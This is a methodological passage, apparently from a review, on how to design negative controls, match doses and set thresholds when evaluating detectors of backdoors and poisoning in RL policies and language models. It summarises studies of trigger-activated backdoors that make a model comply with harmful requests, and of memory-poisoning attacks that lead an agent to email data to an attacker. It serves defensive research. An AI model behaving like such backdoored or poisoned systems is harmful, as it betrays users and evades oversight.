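Whether a failed attack is a negative control depends on what the detector is meant to find. A detector that monitors the reward stream should raise an alarm, because someone did falsify the rewards. For a detector that looks for planted behaviour in a finished policy, the same run is a negative control if tests confirm that the behaviour is absent. Such a run is unusually similar to a successful attack, since it includes the attacker's software, the falsified rewards and the disturbed learning. Lelle's adapters with 5 and 10 poisoned examples were accidental controls of this kind, and the weight-based detector gave both high scores although the trigger hardly worked.

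An attack that fails to make the target policy optimal everywhere may still produce some of the target behaviour, for example by making the agent choose the target action in a third of the relevant states. An alarm on such a policy could be correct. The researcher should measure how often the target behaviour occurs in the failed runs and in ordinary clean runs, and count as negative controls only the failed runs in which it occurs no more or less often than in the clean ones.

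Comparing failed attacks in robust environments with successful ones in vulnerable environments would also mix up the effect of an attack's success with differences between the environments. The theory classifies an environment with respect to a target policy, so the same environment can be vulnerable for one target and robust for another. With the heater, the researcher can run the same attacker twice, aiming once for the high setting and once for the medium one, and keep the environment, learner and software the same. Only the attempt at the high setting can succeed with little falsification of rewards. The failed attempt may involve far more falsified rewards, because the attacker never gets to stop. That makes it a harder test for the detector, and an alarm on it would be difficult to attribute to the planted behaviour.

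### Random rewards that change language models

Work on language models shows that completely random rewards can change a model a great deal, and in a consistent direction, even though they might seem the most innocent control. The experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to, say, a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced this check with rewards unrelated to correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a preprint that reviews this literature, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

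When zero-mean noise is added to a correct reward, the correct answer still earns the highest reward on average. If a coin toss replaces the reward, every answer gets the same average reward, so the objective no longer favors any policy. In the simplest learning rules, the random updates cancel out in the long run, so any consistent change must come from the learning algorithm, the model or the prompts.

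Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards can improve a model's scores. One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. Clipping may amplify what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen's mathematics models includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipped training on random rewards mainly affects how varied the model's outputs are. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this by hypothesizing that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Other researchers argue that clipping is too weak to matter and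 that the outcome depends on the strength of the original model, since gains also appear in some models outside the Qwen family.

The best evidence for contamination comes from tests on new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards gave unstable training with little or no gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. This fits the finding that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test. The evidence is not conclusive, because the studies differ in their prompts and training settings. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the prompt. Leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can lower the starting score, so some of the apparent gain may come from the model learning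 the format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a preprint from October, separates some of these influences. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same outputs with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other, so the effect depends on the model's state before training. It also trained a checkpoint on strings of random tokens. Placing an instruction to solve a mathematics problem around the strings led to a very different outcome from training on the strings alone. The instruction seems to prompt behaviour that the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

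A run with random rewards is a useful negative control for a detector of poisoned language models because nobody chose the rewards to favour any behaviour, but it can still change the model. If every copy of Qwen drifts towards code-style reasoning, training more copies with new seeds would not average the change away. The control could also acquire the attacker's target behaviour if the model already tends towards it. The result may not carry over from one model to another, since Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse with the same kind of reward. A detector that raises no alarm on Llama trained with random rewards has passed an easy test, and it should be tested on Qwen as well.

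## Matching a control to the poisoning it stands in for

Training on random rewards changed Qwen's mathematics models a great deal and Llama very little. As controls for the same attack, these two runs would be tests of very different difficulty, even though the researcher altered the rewards in the same way. A control is a fair comparison only if its dose, the size of the change, is close to that of the poisoning. Researchers can measure dose in two ways, which usually give different results.

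### Equal input and equal effect

With equal input, the researcher alters as much as the attacker does: the same number of training examples or rewards, each by the same amount. With equal effect, the control policy ends up as far from an ordinary clean policy as the poisoned one does. "Far" can mean a loss of return, a change in the weights, or a difference in behaviour such as

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big|,$$

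which averages over test states $s$ and adds up over actions $a$. This distance is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability, and 1 if they have no action in common in any state.

A random control that changes the training data by the same total amount as an attack rarely has the same effect, because the attacker's changes all push the same way while random changes mostly cancel. Suppose an agent takes a certain action 10,000 times during training, and the attacker lowers the reward by 1 on 1,000 of those occasions. The average reward for the action falls by 0.1. If the control also changes 1,000 rewards by 1, but a coin toss decides whether each goes up or down, the average typically shifts by only about $\sqrt{1000}/10{,}000\approx 0.003$. To get a typical shift of 0.1 from coin tosses, the researcher would have to change all 10,000 rewards by 10 each, a hundred times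 the attacker's total alteration. About half of these larger controls would also lower the action's average reward, as the attack did, so some of them could act as attacks themselves.

A harmless redesign with a consistent direction can come closer to matching both the size of an attack's total alteration and how far it moves the policy. For example, a penalty for battery use pushes the agent the same way at every step, so a modest total alteration can move the policy as far as an attack does, but towards a different behaviour.

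Some studies match the input very strictly. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on what language-model agents remember, includes an attack that changes only which experiences an agent keeps, not the pool it chooses from or the number it may keep. Another attack changes only the order in which the agent processes the kept experiences. A detector that counted memories would miss both attacks because neither changes the count.

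Each kind of match removes a different innocent explanation for an alarm:

| Matched quantity | Explanation it removes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of altered rewards or examples | The detector reacts to altered records | How far the policy moved |
| Loss of return | The detector reacts to poor performance | Actions, weights |
| Distance between policies | The detector reacts to any change in behaviour | Weights, altered records |
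| Weight change | The detector reacts to the amount of retraining | Behaviour, altered records |

It is more important to match whichever is closer to what the detector inspects, the poisoning's input or its effect. This is the input for a detector that inspects the reward stream, and the effect for one that inspects a finished model, since it has no access to the altered records. If a detector's score is only the distance between two sets of weights, a control with an equally large weight change will score as high as the poisoned policy, and the detector will fail the test, as it should.

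Matching on lost return is almost useless for backdoors. A successful backdoor leaves the ordinary return intact, so an untouched clean policy would already count as a perfect match. Matching also goes too far if a researcher adjusts a control until it shows the target behaviour as often as the poisoned policy does, because this puts the mechanism of the poisoning into the control.

### Why one dose is not enough

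Suppose a poisoned policy has moved 3 units from a clean reference and scores 0.9 on the detector, while a control has moved 1 unit and scores 0.1. The difference may come from the poisoning or from the extra 2 units of movement. If further controls that moved 2 and 4 units score 0.2 and 0.4, a clean policy that moved 3 units would probably score about 0.3, so movement doesn't explain the remaining 0.6. If the control that moved 4 units scores 1.2 instead, movement could explain the whole difference. The comparison requires controls that moved less than the poisoned policy and controls that moved more, because with only the 1-unit and 2-unit controls, the researcher would have to guess how the score changes beyond 2 units.

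The poisoned runs need a range of doses too, because a larger dose does not always make poisoning easier to detect. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied what they call training intensity, meaning how strongly a model learns from the poisoned examples. It depends on the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate (which scales each weight update) and the number of passes through the data. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which learned to classify either film reviews or hate speech. There were three levels:

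- Moderate training used 3% poisoned examples and stopped once the backdoor worked at least 70% of the time.
- Aggressive training used the same 3%, a learning rate five times as high, and 200 passes through the data.
- Conservative training used 0.5% poisoned examples and half the moderate learning rate, with the same stopping rule as moderate training.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, which gives 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the share of backdoored models that a detector caught fell from 100% to 0%.

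Two of the detectors search for a trigger by making small changes to a candidate and keeping those that lower a loss, which is small when the candidate produces the attacker's label. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, and the loss is nearly flat for a long way around it, so the search has nothing to guide it. Conservative training leaves a slope to follow, but the true trigger still has a loss of about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training. Even if the search found it, the detector would probably not flag it as a trigger. The third detector learns to recognise backdoored models by their weight statistics, using example models trained with default settings. Aggressive training moved the weights far outside the range of those examples.

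All the backdoored models classified ordinary text about equally well, with average accuracies of 91–95%. Anyone who matched doses by this accuracy would have treated the models as equivalent, although their weights had moved very different distances.

The main experiments measured detection only on backdoored models. The matching negative control would be a clean model trained for 200 passes at the high learning rate, and the experiments don't show how often the detectors would flag one. Yan and colleagues also used only one model and changed several settings at once, so the results can't be attributed to the learning rate or the poisoning rate alone.

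### Controls for a detector that reads weights

The preprint *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used several controls aimed at particular generic changes. The models answer questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer in the question. A backdoored model normally gives the correct capital, but agrees with the user's suggestion if the question begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The detector tries to find the trigger without running the suspect model, by measuring how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary.

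The raw score $\sigma(k)$ of token $k$ is the average size of $\Delta W\,x_k$. Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted fine-tuned model, and $x_k$ is the input the token would produce at that point in the network. Khilar found that this raw score was nearly useless. Across all tokens, the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. A token can therefore score high because of the shared base model, even without poisoning.

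Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in clean models:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw score over pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs. The detector scores each token at several places in the network and keeps its highest $z$. The clean pairs go through the same selection as the suspect model. Khilar tried both versions of the score on three backdoored models. The standardised score ranked a piece of the trigger first in all three, while the raw score did so in none.

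**Decoy phrases.** A detector might flag an unusual opening phrase just because the model learned it in fine-tuning, whether or not the phrase triggers anything. To test this, Khilar also trained the models on decoys. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", and the model learned to always answer honestly after them. The detector ranked a piece of the trigger as its top candidate, which was the test for success, for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

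The decoys match the trigger phrase in frequency, but the individual words do not. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "Basalt" each occur in only one. A score that rose only with a word's frequency would also favour the trigger's words. A stricter set of decoys would include words that occur as often as the trigger's words but only in honest examples.

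**Learning-rate controls.** Khilar also used the score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, setting the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models, which all had the same training settings. The detector then wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5–6% above the threshold.

A smaller change to the weights can raise the score, probably because the score measures the suspect's difference from another fine-tuned model. If the suspect's weights have hardly changed, most of that difference comes from the reference model's own fine-tuning. None of the clean pairs has one model that changed so much more than the other.

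Khilar removed the false alarms by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models before comparing them. After rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Rescaling matches the effect after training instead of during it. It only works for quantities that can be rescaled, such as the size of a weight change, and so can't be applied to a policy's choice of route.

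Even weight changes of exactly the same size can affect behaviour differently. In another experiment, Khilar added weight changes to 13 layers of eight backdoored models. Changes taken from a clean fine-tune removed the backdoors from four of the models, while random noise of the same size in the same layers removed none. A control that matches only the size of the weight change can therefore be much gentler, or much more disruptive, than the poisoning.

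The results come from one synthetic task, and the main experiments use models with at most half a billion parameters. The detector picks up a trace of the poisoned training rather than the backdoor itself. In one model that had lost its backdoor during later training, the detector still ranked a piece of the trigger first.

### Mixing ordinary training settings

Khilar's learning-rate test changes one setting at a time. A researcher can also vary several at once, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. Their detector, DistScan, checks models that find and label objects in pictures. It counts how often each label occurs in a model's raw guesses on clean pictures, before the step that removes duplicates. The score measures how far these frequencies are from those in the training data.

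Wang and colleagues trained 18 benign models for each of four combinations of dataset and network, choosing the learning rate, batch size (the number of pictures per weight update) and seed at random. They compared each benign group with three groups of 18 backdoored models, 288 models in all. DistScan raised no false alarms in 11 of the 12 comparisons and flagged one of the 18 benign models in the other.

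Benign models trained with different settings are harder controls than models that differ only by seed, and closer to what a buyer might meet. But when the detector flags a benign model in a mixed pool, the researcher can't tell which setting caused the false alarm. Changing one setting at a time can identify the cause, but it will miss false alarms that require a combination of settings, such as a high learning rate with a small batch. The low false alarm rate is also somewhat optimistic, because the main experiments used the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models.

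The mixed pool leaves out changes in label frequency, the generic change most closely related to DistScan's score. In the attack that makes the model mislabel objects, the backdoored models predicted the attacker's label more often even on clean pictures. A clean model might do the same if it had trained on more examples of that label than the reference counts show. To test this, a researcher could add as many correctly labelled examples of the attacker's chosen class as the attack adds falsely labelled ones, and leave the reference counts unchanged.

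### Sham poisoning

Sham poisoning copies the attack's procedure but leaves out the harmful step. Khilar's development runs include what seems to be an example, an "honest twin" of a backdoored model, trained on the same opening phrases but always with honest answers. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:". Among 49,152 tokens, "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean model, 107th in the honest twin, and between first and fifth in three backdoored models. These ranks use raw scores with the base model as the reference. Exposure to the word in training seems to explain most of the rise in rank, but not the difference between 107th and the top five. Comparing the backdoored models only with the ordinary clean model would have made the whole rise look like an effect of the backdoor.

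Three other studies from 2026 compare closely matched conditions. Each comparison removes some differences and may leave others.

**Fine-tuned language models.** In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one type of attack, the model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the trigger is present. The training data for this attack have three parts: harmful requests with the trigger and compliant answers, the same requests without the trigger and with refusals, and ordinary requests with ordinary answers. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on only the second and third parts.

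The backdoored model and its control share the base model, the task and the clean data, so comparing them removes the effect of fine-tuning on those data. But the control's training data contain neither the trigger nor compliant answers to harmful requests. The control also trains on fewer examples, because the poisoned examples are added to the clean ones. With 9,000 clean examples and a poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoored model trains on 10,000 examples and the control on 9,000.

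Many of the benchmark's poisoned models became easy to jailbreak, so that all sorts of odd inputs, not only the trigger, could make them comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning sign of tampering. But a model might become easy to jailbreak after any training on harmful answers, with or without a trigger. The matched clean control cannot test this because it lacks the compliant answers. Two further shams would help, one that adds the trigger to the extra requests but keeps the refusals, like Khilar's decoys, and another that keeps the compliant answers without the trigger.

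The benchmark also varies the poisoning rate, using 1%, 5% and 10%, although most of the models have the highest rate. Because the control leaves out all the poisoned examples, the difference in size between its training set and the poisoned model's grows with the poisoning rate. A researcher could remove this difference by adding harmless examples to each control.

**Agents with a memory.** In the other two studies, the attacker poisons what a language-model agent stores between sessions. The weights never change, but the studies' control designs are still relevant to training. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies agents that can save notes and send emails. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the agent saves it as a note. In a later session, the agent reads the note and emails information to the attacker's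 address.

Leong examined a rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent reads a note before sending an email. The rule flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and only 40 of 601 sessions in which the attack failed. Those 601 sessions also contained the poison, so they are weak evidence of how often the rule raises false alarms on unpoisoned agents. In a separate experiment with no attack, agents followed the same sequence in 24.7–57.6% of sessions, because people also ask agents to send emails based on their notes. A suitable sham would contain a legitimate note that tells the agent to email an outside address.

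Leong also had to withdraw a conclusion that rested on a poorly matched pair. When the software had already shown the agents the attacker's instruction, they seldom retrieved it from memory, and Leong concluded that they were choosing not to. But in those runs the memory did not contain the instruction. A later experiment kept the prompt the same and changed only the memory. The agent retrieved the instruction in all 108 trials where the memory contained it and in none of the 108 where it did not.

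In the preprint *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked a defence called SED. SED examines an agent's actions, writes a security rule after each harmful episode, and applies the rule later. The attacker tricks the agent into adding an outsider to a private chat channel. SED correctly marks the episode as harmful, but may write a rule so broad that the agent then refuses legitimate invitations.

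Noor and Jiang ran an agent with no learned rules to confirm that the tasks were solvable, but their main control was an agent whose SED memory already contained one ordinary attack of a different kind. This "clean" memory lacks only the attack under study, so the comparison can show more than the effect of having learned any rule. The agent completed all 50 legitimate tasks over ten repetitions with the clean memory, and 18 after the extra poisoned episode.

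The poisoned memory still contains one more harmful episode than the clean one, and that episode concerns the action that the test tasks require. Adding a second ordinary attack to the control would match the number of episodes. Matching the subject is harder, because any harmful episode about chat membership might lead SED to the same overly broad rule. Noor and Jiang even saw SED write such rules with no attacker present, after it misclassified legitimate actions as harmful. A control matched on subject could therefore contain the same mechanism as the poisoning.

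Poisoned episodes after the first had little effect, as they did not make the rule any broader. Comparing only two and three episodes would therefore have shown no response to the dose. To see a response, the researcher would have to start the comparison from zero episodes or make the single episode weaker.

### A procedure for choosing controls

The steps below use the example of an attacker who falsifies a warehouse robot's rewards so that it prefers aisle 3. The detector examines policies after training.

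1. **Name the mechanism.** Write down, before training any controls, what counts as successful poisoning and how to measure it. For the robot, this could be "the altered rewards make aisle 3 the best route, and the policy takes it in at least half of the test episodes".

2. **List the generic changes.** Train a few poisoned and clean policies and measure everything that differs apart from the preference for aisle 3. The poisoned policies may have larger weight changes, a slower start, a lower return or less predictable actions, and they will have visited different places. Add differences in procedure, such as extra training steps or another version of the software.

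3. **Pick one control for each change.** New seeds cover different starting weights and data. Extra randomness in training covers unpredictable behaviour, and a higher or lower learning rate covers the size of the weight change. For altered rewards, use a change that makes some other route the best one, such as a penalty for battery use. A sham run should pass through the attacker's software and have its rewards rewritten without favouring aisle 3. Note in advance what an alarm on each control would mean. If there is money for more runs, a pool with mixed settings can reveal false alarms that no single change produces.

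4. **Match the dose.** This detector never sees the rewards, so equal effect comes first. Choose one measure, such as the distance between policies, and train each control at three or more doses that extend below and above the poisoned policies. Settle the doses without looking at the detector's scores, since it would otherwise be easy to stop at a dose that happens to give the hoped-for answer. Where possible, add a control that alters as many rewards as the attacker did. If some doses cannot be matched, report the gap.

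5. **Verify each control after training.** First check that it moved the policy. If two ordinary clean policies differ in 10% of their actions and the control differs from them in 11%, it has tested little more than a new seed would, and its silence is weak evidence. Then check that it did not install the target behaviour. If clean policies use aisle 3 in 5% of episodes and a control uses it in 60%, that run contains the mechanism, and an alarm on it is correct. A control that uses aisle 3 in 20% of episodes is ambiguous, so report it separately. Run the same check on the poisoned policies, and treat as positive controls only those that meet the definition from the first step. Keep every excluded run on record with its score and the reason for leaving it out.

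## How many control runs are needed, and how to set the threshold

A control run that passes these checks is still only one observation, however long the researcher tests it. The number of control runs limits what the researcher can claim about false alarms and how strict the threshold can be.

### Why the trained model is the unit

A detector that judges whole models gives one verdict per model, so its sample size is the number of separately trained models. All episodes, prompts and tokens from one run share that run's seed, data order and rewards, so extra episodes cannot replace extra runs, as the variance formula for seed changes shows. Suppose a detector examines 500 episodes from each of six clean policies and flags none. Treating these as 3,000 independent tests would put the false positive rate below about 0.1%. But the sample contains only six policies, and zero flags among six is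 compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39%.

Even separately trained models can have too much in common to count as independent. Khilar tested the trigger-reading detector against four variants of an attack that keeps the early layers free of poisoned training. In each variant the detector missed the same two of eight models, both trained with the trigger "Pelican dossier", so Khilar advises treating the four results as one. Similarly, the 14 ordinary backdoors that the detector solved used only six trigger phrases, so they count as 14 observations about new seeds but only six about new phrases.

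For a detector that filters inputs, the input is the right unit to count. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets a threshold from 1,000 clean inputs to a model already known to have a backdoor. Its guarantee limits how many clean inputs to that model the filter rejects, but not how often a detector would flag a clean model as backdoored.

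### What a few silent controls allow

If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ independent clean models all stay silent is $(1-f)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After rescaling, Khilar's detector flagged none of six clean models. At 95% confidence, this rules out a false positive rate above 39%, but six models are too few to rule out any lower rate.

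Small samples also make it hard to set a threshold. A common choice is the highest score among the clean controls. With $n$ controls, the next comparable clean model has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding that threshold, because it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With four controls, the chance is 1 in 5. Khilar used the highest held-out clean score and in one case had only a single clean model to set it, so the chance of a false alarm on the next comparable clean model was 1 in 2.

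| Clean models | Upper bound on the rate if none raises an alarm | Chance that the next clean model beats the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 20% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% |
| 19 | 15% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

The last column is an average over many possible sets of controls. A set of four may have low scores by chance and give a threshold that half of all clean models exceed. The middle column accounts for this possibility. That column also applies to a threshold set at the highest control score, as long as the researcher fixed that rule before seeing the scores.

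The clean models used to set the threshold cannot also show that it works. If the threshold is their highest score, none of them can exceed it. A researcher who tries several rules and keeps the one that best separates clean from poisoned models needs fresh clean models to measure the false positive rate.

Rare but extreme clean models are a particular danger because a small set of controls can miss them. Some learn false shortcuts that resemble backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". If one clean model in 20 had a strong shortcut of this kind, there would be a 74% chance that none of six controls had one.

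### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal calibration applies the ranking argument to set thresholds. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses it in a backdoor detector for image classifiers and gives conditions under which the detector is guaranteed to detect a backdoor.

Their score is based on the idea that a robust trigger which changes an image only slightly must leave a large region of the attacker's class close to ordinary images. The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the model gives each label. It then averages each label's share over the images and uses the largest average as the score. With four classes, a clean model that labels every noisy copy correctly scores 0.25. If a model assigns to the attacker's class 40% of the noisy copies of the other three images and all copies of that class's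 own image, the score is $(3 \times 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55$.

The calibration has four steps:

1. Compute the score of the suspect model.
2. Train $N$ clean models and compute their scores. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 for each of three datasets and 50 for a fourth, using a small set of clean images.
3. Count the clean models that score at least as high as the suspect, and divide by $N+1$ to get a p-value.
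4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 0.05.

The usual conformal formula adds 1 to the count in step 3, for the suspect itself. This matters when there are few controls. With four, the usual p-value can be no lower than 1/5, so a test at the 5% level never raises an alarm. That level requires at least 19 controls. Without the added 1, a suspect that outscores all four controls gets a p-value of zero and raises an alarm, although a clean suspect would outscore all four 20% of the time. With 100 controls, the two versions hardly differ, and clean models would raise alarms 5.0% of the time with the added 1 and 5.9% without it. *CBD* accounts for this difference in its theorem, which bounds the false positive rate with a distribution that depends on $N$.

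Xiang and colleagues also offer the option of discarding the highest control scores as outliers. This lowers the threshold and catches more backdoors, but it gives up part of the guarantee. If the detector discards the top 20%, the limit on the false positive rate approaches

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 24\%$$

as the number of controls grows. In the experiments, average detection rose from 77% to 89%. The false positive rate stayed at zero on two datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from zero to 25%.

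Later detectors often apply the method to data instead of models. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) calibrates on image-caption pairs, most of them poisoned, and limits the chance of accepting a poisoned pair as clean. This error is the opposite of a false alarm. Readers therefore have to check whether a "conformal guarantee" applies to models or data, and which error it limits.

### The suspect must be comparable with the controls

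The ranking argument works only if the suspect's clean counterpart, the model the same supplier would have produced without the poisoning, is exchangeable with the controls. Exchangeable means that shuffling the counterpart among the controls would not change the probability of any set of scores, so the counterpart is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

The controls in *CBD* don't quite meet this condition, because they train on much less data than the models under inspection. Xiang and colleagues instead assume that poorly trained clean models tend to score higher than well-trained ones, and they found this pattern on all four datasets. The threshold therefore tends to be too high, so the detector misses some poisoned models but doesn't raise more false alarms.

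A change in the training recipe can also raise the scores of clean models. Suppose the control scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set to flag the top 5%, which is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If a different learning rate raises every clean model's score by that amount, half of them will exceed the threshold. Running more controls with the old recipe would not correct for this shift. Khilar's false alarms on models with a lower learning rate were a mild case of this problem.

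One remedy is to copy the supplier's recipe. Another is to train controls with every recipe the supplier might have used. Berta and colleagues tried a varied pool in an extension of their mystery-shopping study. The authority's pool had 90 clean and 90 poisoned models, and a separate test pool had 25 of each. But a threshold calibrated on a mixture of recipes only controls the average false positive rate over that mixture. If a tenth of the clean models were trained with an unusual recipe, the detector can flag half of those, flag none of the other clean models, and still have a false positive rate of 5%.

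In some audits, the tester can avoid this assumption by supplying the randomness. *DyePack* (2025) detects whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's test set. The benchmark's owner hides several backdoors in the test set, each with a target answer drawn at random. A model that was not trained on the test set matches each target only by chance, whatever its training recipe. With eight backdoors and ten possible answers for each, such a model has about a 0.5% chance of matching four or more. A tester looking for an attacker's backdoor cannot use this method, because the tester did not choose the target at random.

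### One verdict for each control

A false-alarm rate pooled across different kinds of control depends mostly on which kinds were easiest to train in large numbers. Suppose a detector raises no alarms on 100 seed controls and five on 10 controls with harmless reward changes. Pooling them gives an acceptable-looking rate of 4.5% (5 alarms in 110 runs), even though the detector flagged half of the reward controls. With only ten reward controls, the 95% lower bound on their false-alarm rate is still 22%. Training another 900 seed controls with no alarms would lower the pooled rate to 0.5% without changing the detector.

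A detector should therefore have to pass each control separately. It could pass a control if the upper bound on its false positive rate is below a limit set in advance. If the limit is 5%, each control needs 59 runs without a false positive, or 177 for three controls. Requiring a detector to pass all three doesn't make a lucky pass more likely, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. But it does make a good detector more likely to fail. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% on every control has only a 17% chance of getting through all 177 runs without a false positive.

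Larger samples can allow a few alarms. With 181 runs per control, up to four alarms still give an upper bound below 5% on the false-positive rate, and the same detector would pass all three controls about 89% of the time. This takes 543 training runs in total, which few researchers can afford. A limit of 20% requires only 14 runs per control, all without alarms. A paper that states this bound is more useful than one that reports "no false positives" without a sample size.

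### Testing the difference directly

The raw scores contain more information than the alarms, but researchers can still compare them in the wrong way. Suppose there are ten untouched clean runs, ten reward controls and ten poisoned runs, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1:

| Comparison | Difference in mean score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and untouched | 1.0 | 0.04 |
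| Reward control and untouched | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Poisoned and reward control | 0.2 | 0.66 |

At the conventional 5% level, poisoning has a significant effect and the harmless reward change doesn't, but this doesn't show that the score is specific to poisoning. The poisoned runs scored only slightly higher than the reward controls, and the direct comparison gives no evidence of a difference.

A permutation test compares the poisoned and control runs directly, without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher reassigns the labels "poisoned" and "control" in every possible way and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. With three runs in each group, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so even perfect separation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. With four in each group, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is about 0.014. The researcher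 should also report an estimate of the difference, since a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a large study.

*CBD* tests whether class imbalance alone raises the score, since poisoning adds images to one class. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean models on balanced data and 20 with 4,400 extra images labelled as one class. The mean scores were 0.445 and 0.429 respectively (p = 0.698), and they concluded that imbalance doesn't generally affect the score.

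The p-value alone doesn't support that conclusion, but the reported means and standard deviations allow a better check. They give a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.06 for the effect of imbalance, so a rise of more than about half a standard deviation is unlikely. The data are less informative about the highest scores, which determine how many false alarms occur.

### An audit with a hundred policies

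*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses the trained policy as the unit throughout. Its audit detects forbidden use of data, not poisoning. The audit is for an outsider who wants to check whether a company that promised not to train its language model on customers' uploaded documents broke that promise during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning.

The auditor uploads documents containing a random marker, asks questions about them, and tells the model to insert a specific string into its answer if the marker is present. The auditor then gives slightly better feedback to answers that follow the instruction. These planted examples are the canaries. If the company trains on the documents, questions, answers and feedback, the model may learn to prefer the string when it sees the marker. The technique resembles a weak backdoor, planted as evidence. The audit score is the average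 rise in the log-probability of the string when the marker appears in a document.

For each of two datasets, Chen and colleagues describe 100 separately trained policies, 50 that complied with the promise and 50 that violated it. Every run used a new split of the documents, new canaries and a new seed, and gave one score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the compliant policies' scores. On the question-answering dataset, with canaries making up 1% of the training examples, the AUROC was 0.756 and the audit caught 67% of violating policies. On meeting summaries, the AUROC was 0.762 and the audit caught 60%.

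The 10% false positive rate follows from the threshold rule, since the same compliant policies were used to set the threshold and measure the rate. With 50 of them, the true rate for new compliant policies could plausibly be as high as 20%. The sample size is also slightly unclear, because 67% matches 20 policies out of 30 but no whole number out of 50, and an appendix reports the same results for 30 policies per group.

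The audit includes a negative control without canaries, in which the violating policies still trained on documents and the compliant ones did not. This tests whether ordinary document training raises the score. Chen and colleagues report that scores centred on zero and the AUROC approached 0.5, as it should. They don't report the number of policies or an interval for this check. With ten policies in each group, chance alone could produce an AUROC from about 0.24 to 0.76, so the check might not have revealed a problem as large as the main effect. With 50 in each group, the range would be about 0.39 to 0.61.

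Chen and colleagues compared their method with an older one that plants random text in documents and tests whether the model has memorised it. The older method had an AUROC of 0.537, which did not differ significantly from chance. They did not report a direct test of the difference between the two methods. A rough calculation from their intervals, treating the two results as independent, gives a difference of 0.22 with a standard error of about 0.09, so a direct test would probably have confirmed that their method did better.

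### What no threshold can guarantee

Controls can limit false alarms, but they don't ensure that a detector catches anything. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, examine how far a detector can succeed without knowledge of the attack. In their formulation, a coin toss decides whether a training set of $N$ examples is clean or whether an attacker has replaced a share of it with examples from another distribution. The detector sees the trained model and some additional clean data. Its risk is the average of its two error rates:

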